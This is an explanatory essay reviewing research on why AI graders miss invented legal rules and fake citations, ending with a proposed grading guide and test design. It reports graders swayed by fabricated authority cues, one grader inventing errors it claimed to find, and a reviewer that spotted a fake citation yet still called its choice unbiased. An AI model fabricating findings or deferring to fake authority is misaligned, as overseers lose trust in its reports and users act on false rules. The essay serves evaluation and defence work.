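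The closest thing to a grading guide for invented authority scores whether citations are correct, not how harmful they are. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used a model to sort every numbered legal provision in an answer into one of three groups: correct, nonexistent, or real but not supporting the claim. Of 5,140 citations by 15 models, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% named a real provision that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% named a provision that doesn't exist. Checking only whether each provision exists would have missed about 97% of the bad citations.

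A three-person legal team checked some of the grader's work. The team and the grader agreed on whether an answer had a wrong or invented citation in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, the grader missed a bad citation that the team caught. The guide has no question about what a reader would do with the false provision or what harm would result.

### When the grader can't look the rule up

Liu and colleagues note that lawyers, law clerks and judges still check case citations largely by hand. A grader without a register can't look up the circular, so it has to judge it by how it sounds. Even research on fake citations has used graders with this limit. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) graded answers with Qwen3-8B, a small model that couldn't check whether a cited source exists. The study partly made up for this by telling the model which claims were true, but a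 company grading real conversations doesn't have that information.

Search tools help only if the grader uses them properly. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a model grader with search checked 31,980 citations and rated 57% of the legal ones as real, compared with 34% of academic and 27% of medical ones. It settled nearly half of the legal citations after a single lookup, and rated 90% of those as real. One search may confirm that a case of that name exists without confirming the volume and page, so the study may have undercounted invented law. The models may also have cited real cases more often than real papers. Citations that misstate a real source are even harder to catch, according to *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026).

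An incomplete register can leave graders worse at spotting outdated documents than no register at all. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether four model graders could tell if cited documents were still in force, the same problem that repealed rules pose. With a complete publisher's record, they did nearly as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some entries, the graders caught markedly fewer of the replacements missing from the record than they had from the texts alone. This happened even when the record contained only the true statement that it listed no replacement. The graders seem to have treated the absence of a warning as confirmation that a document was still in force. Labelling the record as incomplete or unverified brought three of the four most of the way back to their performance without it, including their false alarms.

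Graders can also ignore a record they have been given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told thirteen model graders to mark answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with one that conflicted with the models' prior knowledge. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5's fell by no more than 2.8 points on any set. The graders often rejected answers that matched the reference exactly. A grader that has learned a 28-day notice period might similarly reject a correct answer of 21 days, even when given the amended statute. This is probably less of a problem for invented rules, because a model has no memory of a circular that never existed.

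A grader may even make up its findings. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. In the first two rounds, it found 9 of 12 absurd phrases, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain", but only 6 of 12 claims whose meaning the team had reversed. An invented rule is more like a reversed claim, since nothing about it looks odd. In a later round of 48 papers, the model found 4 of 144 planted errors and confidently reported others that weren't in any of the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel".

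Batch size alone is unlikely to explain this failure, although Parekh and colleagues describe it as a failure on large batches. The batches in the last round held eight papers each, and one earlier batch held seven. The model had to open every paper through a link, and it may have failed to do so without reporting it. A grader that can't open a statute book could likewise invent the result of its search. A simple safeguard is a program that checks whether every passage the grader quotes appears in the source.

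### Authority cues and the grader's trust

Research on fake references and graders dates from 2024, when *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, by Guiming Chen and colleagues, compared the biases of people and models. According to *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), Chen's team showed that fabricated citations could make model graders less accurate.

Ye and colleagues then ran their own test on six model graders, using 150 pairs of answers. They recorded which answer each grader preferred, added a made-up citation to one answer and asked again. Because graders sometimes change their choice at random, they also repeated comparisons without changing anything. ChatGPT kept its choice 66% of the time with the fake citation and 91% of the time without it. For GPT-4-Turbo the figures were 85% and 86%, so the citation made almost no difference, and the other four models fell in between.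 Made-up web addresses had less effect than made-up books and quotations. But the measure counts any changed choice, so a grader that rejected an answer because of its fake citation would look as biased as one that preferred an answer because of it.

When Feuer and colleagues added references to a chatbot's answers to raise its scores, the grader, GPT-4o-mini, marked the answers down instead of deferring to the references. Scores fell by 49% when they attached genuine references on the general subject to the end of each answer, and by 48% when they spread five to seven references through the answer, chosen to match what GPT-4 had written on the same question. The grader often called the citations "unnecessary". This shows that GPT-4o-mini penalised clutter, but not that it could recognise a fake reference. In an answer about a benefit, the name and number of a circular seem to be the reason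 the rule applies, so they are not clutter.

The best direct test is more recent. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to bring out common misconceptions. Each grader had to choose between a correct answer in plain words and a wrong one with fabricated citations, institutions and scholarly jargon. The table gives the share of correct choices:

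| Grader | Ordinary instructions | After reviewing its own choice | With a warning about authority cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 65.6% | 74.8% |

With ordinary instructions, Gemma chose correctly about half the time, as it would by guessing. Yin and colleagues don't report how the graders did on the same pairs without the fake citations, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with authority. But in a related test with questions from the same set, the three graders chose correctly 99%, 92% and 93% of the time, even though the wrong answers were worded confidently and the right ones hesitantly. This suggests that most of the errors were due to the fake citations.

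Claude corrected 28 of its 106 wrong choices after reviewing them. In its reviews, it typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still called its choice unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. A grader can therefore detect an invented source without lowering the answer's score. The warning worked better, probably because the grader received it before choosing.

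The warning might also lead a grader to flag the real laws that good answers to legal questions cite. This experiment can't test for that. The correct answer never had a citation, so a grader that penalized every citation would have scored well.

Developers sometimes use model graders to reward a model during training. A grader that gives higher scores to wrong answers with fake citations could teach the model to invent more citations. This is an inference, since Yin and colleagues tested only the grading.

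The evidence on human graders is more limited. Parekh and colleagues cite research by Sharma and colleagues (2024) in which human raters rewarded convincingly written but incorrect answers. In Poland, an examining committee marked AI answers to the exam for members of the National Board of Appeal. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that the models cited nonexistent statutes and misapplied real ones, yet did exceptionally well on style and language. The committee was not misled, and no model produced a sound judgment. But its members were experts who marked law and style separately. A grader who knows no law and gives one overall mark is more vulnerable to what the paper calls a "false sense of legal correctness".

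### Models that defer to a source

Two larger experiments tested models answering questions rather than grading. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated them with a note that a "verified source" supported a particular wrong answer. The note flipped between 45% and 88% of previously correct answers in seven of the models, but only 0.6% in the eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers varied the wording for five of the models, and in all five a hedged suggestion flipped the fewest answers and a "verified source" the most.

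Models can resist a user and still defer to a source. With GPT-5.4, the verified source raised the rate of wrong answers by 34.5 percentage points, while the same wrong answer from a user who claimed to be an expert lowered it by 3.1. When Kumar and Chopra removed a pattern of internal activity linked to sources from three open models, agreement with a false source fell by 64 to 78 points. Removing a pattern linked to users reduced it by at most 11. Training a model not to flatter users may therefore do little to reduce its deference to official-looking text.

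A grader might be harder to sway than these models, because it reads the citation inside the text it is evaluating, and its instructions may tell it to look for faults. The result applies more directly to graders that search, since they also read outside text presented as a source. If a search for Circular 12/2025 returns a page that repeats the chatbot's claim, the grader may accept it. The trivia models also abandoned answers they had learned, whereas a grader probably has no information about an obscure circular and so has even less basis for rejecting the claim.

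AuthorityBench, a benchmark by Khurana and colleagues, presented seven models with true and false claims, either alone or with a real or fabricated citation. Fabricated citations made all seven more likely to get a true claim wrong, by 3 to 22 percentage points. But on false claims, Llama 3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini made fewer mistakes when a fabricated citation was present. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made somewhat more, and DeepSeek V3.2's error rate hardly changed.

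Llama, Claude and GPT also had the largest increases in errors on true claims. The simplest explanation is that a fake citation made these three more likely to reject any claim, true or false. If it had the same effect when they were used as graders, they would flag more invented rules but also more real ones.

Of the four subjects, law showed the smallest effects, which were often too small to distinguish from chance. Khurana and colleagues suggest that the distinctive style of legal citations leads models to apply a higher standard of evidence. However, their fabricated citations consisted of an author, a publication and a year. A made-up law journal article is a much weaker authority cue than a made-up statute, which is presented as binding on the reader. The prestige of the publication made no consistent difference in any subject.

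### Repeated reports of the same false claim

A grader that searches may find several pages with the same invented rule, all copied from one chatbot's answer. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested a similar situation on four model graders. They wrote 80 false claims about made-up people, so no grader could know the answer, and showed each claim with one news report or with identical copies from different outlets. The table shows how many of the false claims the graders accepted:

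| Grader | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Without a report, the graders accepted almost none of the claims. The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note about where the copies came from. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted most claims after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded strongly to the note, but it also rejected every true claim about made-up people when the note was attached, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as information about the number of sources.

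Attributing the copies to Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC did not make any grader more likely to accept them. It made phi4 and Gemini Pro less likely to, perhaps because three rival news organizations wouldn't normally publish identical text. Together with the AuthorityBench result on prestige, this suggests that a famous name has little effect on what a model accepts. Repetition and the word "verified" appear to matter more. None of these experiments named a legislature or regulator, so they don't show whether the same is true of invented law.

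Letting graders answer "unsure" helped somewhat. With that option, phi4 chose it for 68% of the false claims backed by one report, but accepted 96% of them when they were backed by three copies of the report.

### Obedient advice and harm outside the text

Invented rules often tell people to wait, pay, fill in a form or ask permission. A grader may rate this as responsible advice, much as it would an answer that tells someone to see a doctor. No one has tested this directly, but tone does seem to affect graders' scores a great deal. When Feuer and colleagues changed one important fact in each of a chatbot's answers, its score from GPT-4o-mini fell by 13%. When they kept the facts but made the answers sarcastic, the score fell by 96%. The carer's answer is wrong but polite and helpful in tone, so a grader like this one would lower its score only a little.

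If graders see obedience as responsible, they should catch invented permissions more often than invented prohibitions. A grader might object to the MyCity chatbot's advice about tips because taking workers' money sounds wrong, but accept the 26-week wait because it sounds like ordinary bureaucracy. Complaints also miss invented prohibitions more often, so a company that relied on both could still overlook them.

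Graders may also rate the circular "harmless" because its harm is hard to recognise from the text. They would have to know that the rule is false, predict that the carer will wait and work out what she will lose. A grader who sees only one exchange may not even know that the allowance is paid weekly or that the council can't backdate it. This explanation is plausible but also untested. The delay between the text and the harm can't fully explain the rating, because instructions for making a poison also do their damage later, and graders can still recognise that danger from the subject.

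### One directive under two guides

Under a harm-only guide, a grader might score an answer from 0 to 4 for violence, abuse, self-harm and help with crime. The circular contains none of these, so a grader who follows the guide correctly gives it 0.

A guide for invented authority would ask three questions. Suppose that the allowance is £45 a week and the council doesn't backdate claims:

| Question | What the grader finds | Score |
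|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist, and does it say this? | No Circular 12/2025 on the department's list; the allowance rules contain no waiting period | False |
| What would the user do? | Wait 26 weeks before applying | Likely to act |
| What would that cost? | 26 × £45 = £1,170 | Serious |

The circular's absence from the list might not be enough to justify a score of "false", since the list could be incomplete. Here the score is justified because the allowance rules let carers apply immediately. If the grader could find neither document, the right score would be "could not check", and a person should review the answer. A grader forced to choose between true and false would have to guess, and readers of the score couldn't tell.

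The answers to the second and third questions are estimates. If 60% of carers who read the AI's answer would wait, the expected cost is 0.6 × £1,170 = £702 per reader. The company can use this figure in its wider harm estimate. Even with a rough figure, the grader can see that this error matters more than a wrong office address.

### When "harmless" is the right rating

Sometimes an invented rule deserves a low harm score, as when a tenant gets the right appeal deadline with the wrong section number. If graders marked this error as harmful, it would appear in the same report as instructions for making a weapon, and if there were thousands of such errors, staff may miss the serious cases.

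Severity depends on the reader, though, since the same mistake could get a lawyer sanctioned. A grader usually can't tell who will use an answer, so it makes sense to score the most likely use and note any much more serious one. A chatbot sold to law firms should be graded on a stricter scale than one that helps tenants.

Even a trivial invention is false, and a developer needs to know about it because the tendency that produces a harmless wrong section number may produce an invented 26-week wait in the next conversation. If the developer records only severity, it can't see how often the model invents things. Recording only whether each claim is true would show that, but it would count a wrong section number and a lost allowance as one error each.

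Combining falsehood and severity into one score also loses information. Suppose a company rates each from 0 to 10 and takes the average. The wrong section number (10 for falsehood, 0 for severity) and an accurate description of how to poison someone (0 for falsehood, 10 for severity) both average 5. The first answer needs a correction, while the chatbot should never have given the second. Separate scores would also have prevented the mistake in Claude's reviews of its own choices, where an answer's relevance outweighed a citation Claude knew was fake.

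### Testing the graders

The five possible reasons predict different things, so an experiment can tell them apart by changing one feature at a time:

| Change | Reason it tests | Result that would support the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add a question about truth to a harm-only guide | The guide covers only dangerous content | The grader flags more invented rules, even without lookup |
| Give the grader the official register | It can't look the rule up | It flags more invented rules but few extra real ones |
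| Remove the agency's name and the circular number | Authority cues raise its trust | It flags the plain version more often |
| Turn the prohibition into a permission | Obedience looks responsible | It flags the permission more often |
| Describe what the reader did next and lost | The harm comes later | Its severity score rises |

The researchers should use the same claims throughout and pair each invented rule with a real one of similar length, tone and subject. Otherwise graders could identify the invented rules by a cue such as shorter length. The set should include repealed rules, real laws with false content attributed to them, and company policies, with errors ranging from trivial to serious. Some graders should get an incomplete register, because real registers have gaps. Both people and models should take part.

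As an illustration, suppose the test has 100 invented and 100 real claims, and a grader without lookup flags 15 of the invented claims and 5 of the real ones. With lookup, it flags 85 invented claims and 8 real ones. Its overall accuracy rises from (15 + 95) / 200 = 55% to (85 + 92) / 200 = 88.5%.

With 100 invented claims and 100 real ones, the 95% interval for the share of invented claims caught is about 9% to 23% without lookup and 77% to 91% with it, so lookup clearly helps. The interval for the share of real claims flagged is about 2% to 11% without lookup and 4% to 15% with it, so the rise from 5 to 8 false alarms could easily be due to chance.

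Half of the claims in this test are invented, which makes accuracy look like a sensible measure. In real use it can be badly misleading. Suppose that 2% of the official rules in a chatbot's answers are invented. Among 10,000 such rules, 200 are invented and 9,800 are real. If the graders perform as they did in the test, the results are:

| Grader | Invented rules caught | Real rules flagged | Accuracy |
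|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Without lookup | 30 | 490 | 93.4% |
| With lookup | 170 | 784 | 91.9% |

A company that chose its grader by accuracy would choose the one that passes everything, which is 98% accurate but catches no invented rules. The grader that catches 85% of them ranks last on accuracy because real rules are so common that, even with a low false-alarm rate, it wrongly flags more real rules than it catches invented ones.

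Two separate figures are more informative: the share of invented rules caught and the share of real rules flagged. The company can also report what share of the rules that pass are invented. This is 2% if the grader passes everything, about 1.8% if it grades without lookup, and about 0.3% if it grades with lookup. The 2% has to come from a random sample of real answers, not from the test.

The grader with lookup raises 954 flags, but only 170, or about one in six, are correct. Whether staff should check them all depends on how serious the inventions are. At £5 per check, this would cost £4,770. If the average invented rule would cost a reader £100, catching 170 prevents £17,000 in losses. If most are wrong section numbers that cost readers about £1 each, the checks prevent only about £170 in losses, and the company would do better to check only the flags that its grader also scores as serious.
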